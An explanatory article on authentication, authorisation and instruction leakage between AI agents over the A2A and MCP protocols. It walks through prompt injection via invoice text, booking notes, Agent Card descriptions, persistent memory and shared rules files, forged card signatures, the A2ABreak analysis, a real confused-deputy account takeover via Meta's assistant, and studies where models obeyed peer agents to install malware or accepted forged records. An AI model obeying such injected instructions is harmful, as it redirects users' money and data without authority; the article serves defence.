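# Authentication, authorisation and instruction leakage between AI agents

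## How agents exchange messages, and what a receiving agent must decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and exchanges messages with people or other programs. Since 2025, agents from different organisations have had shared protocols for sending each other tasks and answers, the main one being Agent2Agent (A2A). Any program that receives a request must establish who sent it (authentication) and whether the principal, meaning the person, organisation or program on whose authority the request is made, may have the action carried out (authorisation). An agent has the further difficulty that its model reads requests, data and instructions as one run of ordinary language. An instruction mixed in with the data can steer the agent immediately, and it can also persist and steer that agent or another one weeks later.

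### What an agent reads, does and remembers

A language model on its own produces text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining MCP*), and the application around it carries out operations such as looking up a record or sending a payment. The application tells the model which operations are available. In a tool call, the model writes out an operation and the values to use, and the application runs it and gives the model the result as more text. Because the application runs the call, a check in its code can stop a payment whatever the model wrote.

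A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. It holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, results of tool calls and messages from other agents. The application clears this text at the end of a session, which is one continuous run of interaction. Some agents also have persistent memory, which consists of notes, files or records that they keep after a session and read in later ones. For example, an assistant might save a note that an employee prefers trains and load it again months later.

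Everything in the context window reaches the model as text, with no dependable boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this by getting a model to follow text as an instruction when it received that text as material to process. Suppose an employee asks her company's expense assistant to enter a hotel invoice, and the small print contains an instruction for any software reading it to send the reimbursement to a different bank account. A clerk would find this odd and ignore it, but the model may change the account as well as enter the total. The employee did not want the account changed, and the hotel has no authority over where her company sends money.

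### The Agent2Agent protocol

A2A is an open standard that lets one agent, the client, hand work to another, the remote agent. Rijo (2026) describes the exchange in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. The client first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a machine-readable JSON document usually kept at a fixed web address on the remote agent's domain. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it receives requests and the login methods it accepts. The client then logs in and sends a message with one or more parts, each containing text, a file or structured data. The remote agent either answers directly or opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier. A task starts in the submitted state and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Two other states pause it until the client supplies more information or credentials. The remote agent returns results as artifacts,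 such as documents or blocks of data.

One request can grow into a long exchange. A2A uses a field called the context identifier (contextId) to group several tasks and messages into one conversation.

The client sees only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. This lets two firms cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but neither can inspect the other's agent to find out how a particular sentence got into a message.

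Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues argued in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2025) that companies would get the full benefit of their agents only if the agents could work together. Until then, developers had to write custom code for every pair of agents built on different software. On 23 June 2025, Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026, and its additions included signed Agent Cards (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). By November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

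In August 2026 A2A moved again, becoming a hosted project of the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs and which focuses on software for agents. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation has more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch in December 2025, and that its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A steering committee was already setting A2A's technical direction before the move. Dumbris's *A2A v1.0 Is Here* (2026) listed the committee's members in March as AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow.

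### How A2A differs from the Model Context Protocol

The same foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which began at the AI company Anthropic. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) calls MCP the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its tools and databases, and A2A the horizontal layer, which connects peers (agents that exchange messages with each other, often under different organisations' control). In The Information's *Panel Recap*, Rao Surapaneni of Google Cloud distinguished the two by ownership. He said MCP works well for a developer or department with full access to the data and tools, and A2A is used when work crosses between silos.

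An MCP tool offers a set of operations and returns an answer, whereas a peer agent has its own model and makes choices as it works. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* gives the example of FoldRun, an agent for predicting protein structures, which picks one of several prediction models to suit the molecule and adjusts its settings according to the confidence of its predictions. A peer may also reply with questions or hand part of the job to someone else.

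Many jobs use both protocols. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a trip booking in which a user's agent reads her calendar through MCP and then passes the booking to a travel agent over A2A. The travel agent makes the reservation through MCP and sends her name and dates to a hotel agent over A2A. This is a short delegation chain, in which one agent passes a task to another, which may pass it on again. The user dealt with only one agent, but her details reached two others and a booking system. Injected instructions can arrive through either protocol. For example, a tool may return a document that a stranger wrote.

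### How widely firms use A2A

Estimates of A2A's reach depend heavily on what is counted. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (9 April 2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations, up from just over 50 at the launch a year earlier. That figure doesn't show how many supporters have agents exchanging live traffic, but some clearly do or are about to. The Agentic AI Foundation points to Huawei, which has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with phone makers' assistants over the same protocol, so that users can ask the assistant to start a message or a call.

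Rijo's article of 12 November 2026 gives a much smaller figure in its caption, with 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A. This matches the October 2026 audit by Kochar and colleagues, who recorded which protocols 22 companies use in their own products and found MCP at 16 of them and A2A at 5. Including partner platforms and third-party packages raises the totals to 18 for MCP and 12 for A2A. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, for example, can run in A2A agents on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, although none of the four developers uses A2A in its own products.

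"AI firms" is a loose description of the sample. It combines the ten largest technology companies with ten highly valued AI companies and two chatbot developers, so it includes the chip makers TSMC and SK Hynix. Four of the 22 had no publicly available product. The number of firms using A2A is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's text gives five but its company-by-company tables show six, including Samsung. The tables list Tencent as a firm whose models or platforms merely work with A2A, but the audit covered only a Tencent chatbot and a Tencent cloud platform, not WeChat. The paper was a preprint that no journal or conference had accepted when Rijo (2026) reported on it in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*.

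The figures of 150 and 5 are compatible because the large cloud providers have built in A2A for customers to switch on, while few of the biggest developers have put it into their own products. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data similarly described users who are still building single-task agents. The firm itself relies heavily on MCP and does not yet use A2A much. Even so, A2A was the only agent-to-agent protocol that Kochar and colleagues found in use at more than one company. Firms that connect their agents through A2A have to provide for themselves whatever it leaves out.

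### A request for a booking record

An employee back from a business trip might ask her company's expense assistant to file her claim. The assistant can see the card payment but has no breakdown of the hotel bill, so it needs the booking record from the travel firm that arranged the trip. The expense assistant (the client agent) reads the Agent Card of the travel firm's agent (the remote agent), logs in and asks for the record. The remote agent looks up the reservation with a tool call and returns the record, which contains the hotel, dates, price and a free-text field for notes. The expense assistant then fills in the claim and submits it to the company's finance system.

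Both agents receive messages. The travel firm's agent receives a request, and if it trusts that request too readily, it may hand over a stranger's itinerary or cancel a booking. The expense assistant receives a reply, and the notes in that reply may come from the hotel, the traveller or anyone else who could write to the reservation. A reply deserves as much suspicion as a request, but it is easy to trust a reply more because the assistant asked for it.

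For every message that comes in, the receiver has four questions to answer:

- Who sent this?
- Who first asked for it?
- May it cause this action?
- May the receiver keep it?

A login identifies only the immediate sender. When the travel firm's agent checks the credential, the result shows that the call came from the company's expense assistant, but not who, if anyone, prompted the assistant to make it. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, describes the protocol's authentication as strictly hop-by-hop, so each login covers only the two parties on one connection.

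The credential therefore does not show who first asked. The employee or her manager may have wanted the record, or the request may have come from a sentence in an invoice that the assistant had just read, and the travel firm would see the same valid credential in each case. Engineers at the cloud data company Eon ran into this gap when they moved three specialist agents of their in-house assistant behind A2A. Rachel Neriya Schifter writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (the record of where information came from and who handled it) for a second person to check an answer. The team says it would still choose A2A again.

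A receiving agent must decide separately what an authenticated caller may do. A2A specifies how agents prove who they are but leaves this decision to each deployment, as *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) observes in a study of nuclear regulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reporting agent that might answer read-only queries from any authenticated agent but accept changes only from agents with a specific permission. Similarly, the travel firm's agent could let the expense assistant read records of its own company's trips but not cancel any trips. The expense assistant can take the amount of a claim from a booking record without letting the record change the account that receives the money. The decision is harder in a chain of agents, because part of the authority comes from an earlier link. *Authorization Propagation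 in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats inherited authorisation and authentication of the current request as separate checks.

Deciding whether to keep a message is separate from deciding whether to act on it. The company has good reason to store the hotel's name and the price with the claim, but no obvious reason to store the notes field, and even less reason to let its assistant read that field again next month. The sender also has no standard way to ask the recipient to delete a message after use, because existing agent protocols have no fields for privacy preferences. Rijo singles out this gap as the audit paper's central technical finding.

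Answering one of the four questions does not answer the others. The travel firm's agent may be what it claims to be, and the employee may have asked for the record, but the notes may still contain a sentence that should not affect a bank account or be saved in the assistant's memory.

### Where an instruction can outlive its message

Clearing the context window removes a message from the model's input, but the message can come back if the system has stored a copy. This matters most in three places.

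The stored state of a conversation is the most ordinary of them, since A2A tasks can run for a long time and something has to keep track of them. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a software library for building A2A agents, has a storage component that saves each task with its status, artifacts and message history. It also saves the context of the conversation in whatever form suits the agent. Suppose the travel firm uses such a store. The expense assistant writes on Monday, copying in a few lines from an invoice, and writes again on Thursday under the same context identifier. The travel firm's agent can then load Monday's text back into its context window, including the instruction in the invoice lines, without anyone resending it.

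Persistent memory carries text from one conversation to the next. Kochar and colleagues built a small demonstration in which a user tells an assistant that she is vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in the next session. By default, the assistant archives the first session, recalls it in the second and builds a model of her behaviour from it. With her privacy preferences set, it discards the first session when that session ends and recalls nothing. Carrying over a dietary habit is harmless, but an injected instruction could be carried over in the same way. If the expense assistant's summary of a session mentions a new account for reimbursements, the assistant uses that note for next month's claim as though the company had written it. In cross-session instruction leakage, an instruction from one session influences an agent in a later session, where nobody authorised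 it. Researchers have measured how often deliberate attacks on memory succeed.

A shared file can carry an instruction to agents that had no part in the original exchange. AGENTS.md, another project of the Agentic AI Foundation, is a standard format for giving agents a software project's conventions and operating instructions, and an agent that opens the file treats its contents as instructions to follow. An office might keep its travel rules in a similar document, which several agents read and some can edit. If the expense assistant copies a line from the booking notes into those rules, a purchasing agent that has never contacted the travel firm may act on it the next morning. The line would remain in the document even if someone deleted the conversation and wiped the expense assistant's memory.

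## Checking who the other agent is, and what that check proves

Before the expense assistant sends anything about an employee's trip, it needs to confirm that the other agent belongs to the travel firm. The travel firm needs the same assurance about the expense assistant before it releases a booking record. A2A handles both checks with the certificates, keys and tokens that websites already use. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer can depart from with good reason, and MAY for an option. Several identity checks are only a SHOULD or a MAY, so two agents can both comply with the protocol and still differ greatly in how thoroughly they check each other.

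### Fetching the Agent Card

A server must make its Agent Card available. A client can fetch the card from a fixed path on the agent's domain, look it up in a registry of agents, or use an address that a developer has entered. The expense assistant's company has a contract with the travel firm, so its developers can enter the address that the firm gave them. If an assistant instead searches a public registry for any agent that can look up hotel bookings, it depends on how carefully the registry's operator vets the entries.

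The client has to rely on the card before it has any reason to trust it. *Card Signing*, by the developers of the agent-building framework AG2, explains that someone who alters the card in transit, or substitutes another, can send the client's calls to a different host, remove a login requirement or add skills that the agent lacks.

A server can also offer an extended card, which a client MUST authenticate to fetch. The travel firm might list booking lookups only on this card. This hides the skill from unauthenticated clients, but it doesn't help a client decide whether the public card is genuine.

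### Verifying the card's signature

An agent's operator can choose to sign the card. This option is fairly recent. Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* had no field for a signature. The operator computes the signature from the card's content with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the content hasn't changed since.

The signer and the verifier must first agree on the exact bytes being signed. Two JSON documents can hold the same data with the fields in a different order, and a signature made for one would fail on the other. The operator therefore MUST convert the card to a standard form that sorts the fields and strips unneeded spaces. The operator also leaves out the signature field, because a signature can't cover itself. In the specification's example, the operator removes an empty list of extensions but keeps an empty list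 of skills, because every card must have a skills field. A developer who gets these rules wrong will produce signatures that fail on genuine cards.

The operator signs the standard form of the card and attaches a header. The header MUST name the signing algorithm and identify the key (kid), and it MAY give an address where clients can download the public key (jku). The client takes the public key from that address or from its own store of trusted keys, rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature against it. The Agentic AI Foundation published an interactive demonstration in which readers alter a card and watch the change in its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content. A2A's software kits include functions for signing and verifying, so developers don't have to write the cryptography themselves.

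A client SHOULD verify at least one signature before it trusts a card, and it MUST NOT use an expired or revoked key. But signing is optional (a MAY), so a client that refuses every unsigned card will turn away some fully compliant agents. In AG2, developers have to switch on signing and verifying separately, so the travel firm could sign its card without any client checking the signature.

### Connecting and logging in

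In production, agents MUST encrypt their connections, which over the web means using TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. When the connection opens, the server presents a certificate, and the client SHOULD check that a trusted certificate authority issued it. Without this check, the client may have an encrypted connection to an impostor.

Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority confirms at least that the applicant controls the domain. A successful TLS check therefore shows that the client has reached the domain it meant to reach. It doesn't show which company runs the agent, and a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a domain that looks like the travel firm's. The check also covers only the domain where the agent answers, while the agent's card can name a provider whose website is on another domain, as the specification's sample card does with placeholder addresses.

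The card lists the accepted login methods, but the client must then obtain a credential outside A2A. For example, an administrator at the travel firm might open an account for the expense assistant and issue it a secret. Red Hat (2025) pointed out in a guide to A2A security that the operator must not publish credentials in the card.

The client sends the credential in an HTTP header with every request, and the server MUST authenticate every request and reject any with a missing or invalid credential. A client that logged in earlier can't use the task's identifier in place of a credential on later requests. This rule may have a gap, because the server authenticates according to the requirements it has declared, and the card's list of login methods is optional. An agent that declares no login method can apparently answer anyone without breaking a rule, though version 0.2.1 advised against this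 in production.

Once the server has identified the caller, it must decide what the caller may access. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, cites a rule that requires authorisation checks on every operation and limits each operation to what the caller may access. If the expense assistant lists its tasks, the travel firm's agent MUST leave out any the assistant isn't allowed to see. It also SHOULD give the same error for a task that doesn't exist as for one that belongs to someone else, so that a caller can't discover other companies' tasks by guessing identifiers.

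For a slow job, the travel firm's agent may report back later by calling an address that the expense assistant supplied. The remote agent is now the caller, and it MUST include the credentials that the client asked for. The client MUST check that the notification concerns a task it expects. Verifying where the notification came from is only recommended (SHOULD), although a forged "completed" message could do as much harm as a forged request.

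A remote agent sometimes needs a second credential in the middle of a task, such as access to an airline's system. In August 2025, Red Hat described clients passing these credentials in the body of a message. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the default and requires the agent to arrange to receive them outside the A2A exchange unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, because a credential inside a message is exposed to every agent that handles the message.

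### What each login method proves

An API key is a long secret string that the server issues to a client. A valid key proves that the caller has the string. Because the client sends the same string every time, anyone who copies it from a log or a compromised machine can use it until the server cancels it. The specification lets agents accept the key in a header, a cookie or the web address. Putting it in the web address is risky because servers routinely log addresses. If the company gives the same key to three of its agents, the travel firm can't tell which of them is calling.

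With OAuth, a separate authorisation server issues a token, usually for a limited time and with stated permissions called scopes. The travel firm's agent can check who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether its scopes include reading bookings. What the token proves about people depends on how the assistant got it. If the expense assistant logged in as itself, the token identifies only the assistant. If the employee logged in and approved the access, the token can also show that she once allowed the assistant to read bookings, but not that she asked for this booking today. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

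Mutual TLS requires both the client and the server to present certificates. The client proves that it holds a private key without sending the key, so a thief who copies the traffic gets no credential to reuse. Version 1.0 includes this method among its login options, but version 0.2.1 did not. Mutual TLS is the strongest of the three methods against copied credentials, but it identifies only the program or machine that holds the key.

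None of these methods helps if an instruction in an invoice prompted the call, because the expense assistant still logs in with its own genuine credential. AGNTCY wants an agent to be able to prove cryptographically what it may do "right now, for this specific piece of work". A valid login proves much less, because a scope for reading bookings normally covers every booking the client reads until the token expires.

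### What the checks leave open, field by field

Suppose both sides do everything the specification recommends. The travel firm signs its card, the client verifies the signature and the certificate, and the server checks the login. The following fields still contain information that neither side has checked.

| Field | What the checks establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name on the card | The holder of the signing key published this name | Whether the key holder is that organisation |
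| Agent's address on the card | The server at that address controls the domain | Whether the domain belongs to the named provider |
| Skills on the card | The key holder published this list | Whether the agent can do any of it |
| Role of a message | Whether it came from the client or the remote agent | Whether a person wrote it |
| Text of a message | The logged-in peer sent it, and nobody altered it on the way | Who wrote it, and whether it is true |
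| Link to a file | The peer sent this link | What the file contains when the recipient opens it |
| Artifact | The remote agent returned it | Whether the agent did the work, and did it correctly |

The role field has two values, "user" and "agent", but "user" means only that the message travelled from the client to the server. If the expense assistant writes a request because of a sentence in an invoice, the message has the role "user" although no person wrote it. If a developer passes this label straight to a language model, the model may treat the request as coming from a human.

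A2A handles identity in the connection, not the message, so messages have no required author field. Neither messages nor artifacts have a signature field. TLS protects them in transit, but once the expense assistant has saved a booking record, it has no signature from the travel firm to show a third party where the record came from.

An agent can use an extension to add information about sources. The specification gives the example of a research summary with a list of citations attached. But the same agent writes both, so its login is no better evidence for the citations than for the summary. Likewise, the travel firm's agent can pass every check without showing who wrote the notes in a booking record.

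### How A2ABreak searched for gaps in the rules

The table above is based on reading what each check covers. *A2ABreak*, a paper by four researchers at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, looks for gaps more systematically. The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 short formal statements, 283 of which described a change of state. From these they built a finite-state machine, which maps the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. The final version has 37 states and 76 transitions. One full run cost about $41 in model fees.

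The researchers then had a model search the map for paths that broke one of the protocol's security goals, such as a sensitive step with no authorisation check before it. A second stage tried to refute each candidate by tracing the path and looking for a rule that would block it. Three of the researchers reviewed the remaining candidates by hand.

The analysis assumes throughout that everyone, including the attacker, obeys the rules. The attacker has logged in properly, sends only valid messages and follows every MUST and SHOULD, and all optional safeguards, such as card signing, are switched on. An attack that works under these conditions comes from the rules themselves, so a developer can't prevent it just by following them more carefully.

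The assumption also limits how far the findings apply to real systems. A deployment that never verifies signatures has weaknesses that the study excluded, and one that adds its own checks may have closed some of the eleven gaps. The team analysed the specification's text and did not attack running agents. The paper groups its findings by stage of the exchange, as follows.

| Stage | Gap | What it threatens |
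|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody vouches for advertised skills | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Discovery | Weak basis for trusting signing keys | Confidentiality |
| Initiation | One client can enter another's conversation | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Task execution | Updates keep flowing after access ends | Confidentiality |
| Task execution | No integrity check on results sent in pieces | Integrity |
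| Task execution | Conditions can change between a check and the action | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Task execution | Nobody verifies the address for notifications | Availability, confidentiality |
| Interruption | Permissions can widen during a task | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Interruption | The original requester's identity disappears along a chain | Confidentiality |
| Interruption | Agents delegate in a circle and wait for one another | Availability |
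| Interruption | No time limit on paused tasks | Availability |

None of the eleven findings falls in the authentication stage of the paper's map. The login between two parties seems to do its limited job, and the problems come from what the protocol lets them do before and after it. The researchers reported the two findings they considered most severe to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes. One finding is about entering another client's conversation, and the other is about lost identity.

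### How far to trust the A2ABreak figures

*A2ABreak* reports a precision of 73.3% and an F1 score of 84.6%. Precision is the share of reported problems that turn out to be real. Over five runs, the search produced 17 different candidates, and the automated second stage accepted 16 of them. The human reviewers found that one of the 16 was a duplicate and that existing rules already prevented four others. That left 11 real problems among 15 distinct candidates, which gives the precision of 73.3%.

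The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of all real problems that a method finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

With a precision of 11/15, an F1 of 84.6% requires a recall of 100%, which would mean the method found every vulnerability of this kind in A2A. The researchers had no independent list of vulnerabilities to check that against. They measured recall against their own verdicts on the candidates the method produced, so a gap that none of the five runs proposed could not count as a miss. The recall figure is therefore almost no evidence of how many gaps remain. Precision is more useful, although the reviewers who decided which findings were real were among the paper's authors.

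The automated stage had approved the four candidates that were overturned, so roughly a quarter of its distinct approvals were wrong. Anyone who reuses the method should allow time for human review, which took the authors about 15 minutes or less per finding.

Two further tests give some idea of how well the approach works. In the first, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map and asked it for attacks. It proposed nine over two runs, and the second stage rejected all of them, mostly because existing rules already blocked them. In the second, the researchers ran the map-building steps on 14 other protocols for which reference maps exist. With a language model matching differently worded labels, the method recovered 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions. But it produced 804 transitions in all, so most had no counterpart in the reference maps. The researchers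 explain that their method records every behaviour in the text, while the reference maps are coarser. That may well be right, but the accuracy of the A2A map remains uncertain because no reference map of A2A exists. The eleven findings are better treated as questions to ask of a deployment than as a complete inventory.

### Whose key signed the card

The paper doesn't give a worked attack for its finding on signing keys, but the specification's verification steps suggest how one could work. A fraudster could publish a card with the travel firm's name on it, sign it with his own key, and put an address in the signature's header where clients can download the matching public key. A client that fetches the key from there will find that the signature is valid. This proves only that the card's signer controls the key at that address, which the fraudster does. HTTPS doesn't help, because he can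 have a genuine certificate for his own domain.

To catch the forgery, the client needs the travel firm's real key from somewhere other than the card. The specification says that clients MAY keep a store of trusted keys for known providers, and *A2ABreak* assumes that every optional safeguard is on. A client with such a store would reject a forged card in the name of a provider it knows, as long as it doesn't also accept keys from the address in the card. Under the paper's own assumption, then, the gap seems to matter mainly when a client meets a provider for the first time. This happens often to an agent that finds its partners through a registry, but rarely to the expense assistant, because its company can get the travel firm's key when the two companies sign their contract.

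### Skills that nobody has vouched for

A skill on an Agent Card consists mainly of an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, all text written by the operator. *A2ABreak* describes an attack in which a malicious operator advertises a skill in a sensitive field and waits for a client to choose its agent. The client logs in and sends a task containing confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result, which other agents may then build on. Every message is valid, so the protocol raises no error.

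The finding matters most for systems that choose their partners automatically. A client agent may read a description and send confidential records seconds later, whereas people usually look into a supplier before they hand over such records. The same limitation applies to any business that advertises, since a web browser doesn't check whether a plumber can fix boilers, and the specification describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept".

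The researchers propose that a third party could sign a statement about a particular skill, naming the skill, the agent, its signing key and a period of validity. Clients would check the statement before sending a sensitive task. They would need to get the third party's key from a source they had configured themselves, never from an address in the card. In the researchers' formal model, the attack succeeded against A2A's existing protections but failed when the signed statement was added. In practice, somebody would still have to examine agents and take responsibility for the results. The researchers also say that such a statement would not cover how an agent behaves while it runs. An agent that passed an examination could still mishandle a client's data later.

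### Instructions in a card's descriptions

The free-text fields that can mislead a client about an agent's skills can also hold instructions to the client's model. The card has a description of the agent, and each skill has a description and may have example requests. The specification intends the agent's description to help both people and other agents understand its purpose, so a client will often put these texts into its model's context window when it chooses between agents. A malicious operator can write a description that steers the model towards choosing the operator's agent or including information that the task doesn't need. This is prompt injection, and it can work before the client has logged in or sent a message.

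The signature on an agent's card covers the description along with the rest of the card, so it shows that the operator published exactly this text and that nobody changed it on the way. If the operator wrote a malicious instruction into the description, the signature will still be valid and the client will receive the instruction intact. Signing does stop an outsider from adding an instruction to an honest firm's card, provided that the client already has the firm's real key.

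A client can reduce the risk by keeping these texts away from its model. The expense assistant's developers could approve the travel firm's agent in advance and have ordinary code select it by its address and skill identifier, so the model never needs to read the description. An assistant that has to choose among unfamiliar agents can't avoid the text so easily, because it has little other information about them. Its developers can still have code limit which data it may send and to whom, whatever the model proposes after reading the description.

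## Deciding what an authenticated agent's message may cause

Suppose the travel firm's agent passes every identity check and returns the booking record with a request to pay the reimbursement into a different account. The expense assistant can tell from the login which agent sent the request, but the company has to decide from its own rules whether the travel firm may redirect an employee's money.

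*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identity and authorisation from trust propagation, its term for whether a request's original authority and source stay recognisable as it passes between components. A system can handle one of these correctly and still fail on another. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP server, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that an attacker exploited with a valid credential. The login worked as intended, but no policy limited what the attacker could do after logging in.

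### What follows from "the travel firm says so"

Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows and Edward Wobber made this distinction precise in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). In their notation, "A says s" means that principal A has made the statement s, which can be a fact or a request. Let T be the travel firm and p the statement "the reimbursement goes to the new account". A successful login establishes that T says p.

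The logic contains no rule that leads from "T says p" to p. The receiver needs a further premise, usually abbreviated as "T controls p", which means that if T says p, then p holds. The full argument has three lines:

1. T says p (from the login).
2. T controls p, that is, (T says p) → p (from the company's policy).
3. Therefore p.

A stronger login makes line 1 more certain but does not affect line 2. Line 2 also concerns only one statement at a time. The company may accept that the travel firm controls the statement "the room cost €412", because the firm made the booking, but reject the claim that it controls p.

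The employee does control p. If the travel firm "speaks for" her, anything it says counts as said by her, so p follows. She has to grant that relationship, because the firm can't create it by claiming it. Delegation tokens are one way to record the grant.

Now suppose the hotel, H, wrote the new account number into the booking notes. An accurate report of the message would be "T says that H says p". The company has no reason to give the hotel any say over reimbursements, so this message doesn't justify changing the account. But if the travel firm's agent reads the notes and writes the request in its own words, the expense assistant receives "T says p", which doesn't show that the request came from the hotel. The travel firm has then relayed the hotel's instruction under its own name, even though the firm is honest and its login is valid.

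The table applies this reasoning to one authenticated message from the travel firm's agent that makes three requests.

| Request in the message | Who has authority over it | What the expense assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim for this trip, to match it with the booking | The company, which lets the assistant read a claim while working on it | Read it, and keep the contents inside the company |
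| Change the account that receives the reimbursement | The employee, through the payroll system | Refuse, and tell the employee about the request |
| Send the travel firm the employee's card statement | The company and the employee, file by file | Hold the file until a rule or a person approves this recipient |

The login is equally valid in all three rows. The requests can also do more harm together than separately, because the assistant could read a confidential claim and then include it in a file it is allowed to send. Lazer and colleagues built a test of this kind, in which an agent has permission only to summarise a report but also has tools for reading, encoding and writing files. An injected request is designed to make the agent chain those tools so that a secret ends up in the output.

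### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for its debugging output. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file.

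The compiler was a deputy with authority from both the system and the user, and it used the system's authority to carry out the user's request. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and it was. Hardy proposed that a caller pass the permission to use a file along with the file's name. A user without permission for the billing file would then have had no permission to pass to the compiler.

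Meta's customer service assistant failed in a similar way in 2026. Meta had given it the power to modify accounts. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that attackers used this power by asking the assistant to change the contact email and password on other people's accounts, including those of Barack Obama and the US Space Force, and it did.

Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, attributes the failure to the tool's design. In his reconstruction, the model could fill in both the account and the email address for a password reset. He would have let the model supply only the address and had the surrounding code determine the account. An attacker could still have persuaded the model, but the model could not have specified someone else's account.

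The expense assistant is a deputy too, if it can change payment details for employees and also reads text from hotels. It does have permission to change an account, but it makes a mistake if it uses that permission on behalf of someone who doesn't have it.

### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

A company cannot rely on the model itself to refuse a suspicious request from a peer agent. In mid-2025, *The Dark Side of LLMs*, by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, reported tests of 18 models in agents with command-line access. The tests tried to make the agents install malware. The attack succeeded against 17 models (94.4%) when it came in a user's prompt, 15 (83.3%) when it came in a retrieved document, and all 18 when another agent passed on the command.

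These percentages count models, and the researchers counted a model as vulnerable after a single success. Each model faced six versions of the attack, with up to three attempts per version. If a model gave in on 10% of attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one success in 18 attempts would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

Models that refuse most of the time could therefore still produce a result of 100%. The difference between the routes also depends on very few models. Only Llama 4 refused the instruction from the user but obeyed it from the peer, and only Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused it from the document.

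The receiving agent also had a different role from the agents in the other tests. Its only job was to execute the calling agent's instructions, and the researchers deliberately kept its standing instructions minimal. It may have obeyed as much because models do the job they are given as because they especially trust other agents. Still, developers could plausibly build an agent only to execute instructions, and the experiment is good evidence against relying on such an agent to protect itself.

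*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) isolates the effect of a sender's name on trust by holding everything else fixed. Its benchmark has 1,890 tasks, each run by an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among sub-agents. The orchestrator takes advice from four sub-agents, one of which has a hostile goal. The benchmark can change the name that the orchestrator sees without changing the model behind it.

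Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, sent models the same false report by different routes. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer. The second figure is rough because it rests on few trials, but the gap is large. A model seems more likely to believe text that answers a task it has set than the same text in an unprompted message. The booking record is such an answer, because the expense assistant asked for it.

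The same paper tested two widely used coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, with recent models. The researchers placed forged records among genuine files and asked factual questions about the contents. Each forgery had two visible defects: it predated the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. A strong model searched the files itself in one condition and had to rely on a sub-agent's report in the others. The table shows how many of 180 questions received the forger's answer.

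| Assistant and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker sub-agent reads | Equally strong sub-agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a false expert note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, a false expert note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, a false correction notice | 172 | 180 | Not tested |

Delegating the reading to a weaker model caused the failures in the first three rows, since there were almost none when the sub-agent was equally strong. The last row qualifies the paper's headline claim that strong models reading for themselves went wrong only twice in 1,080 trials. That total excludes the forgeries that fooled them directly, one of which fooled Codex's strong model almost every time.

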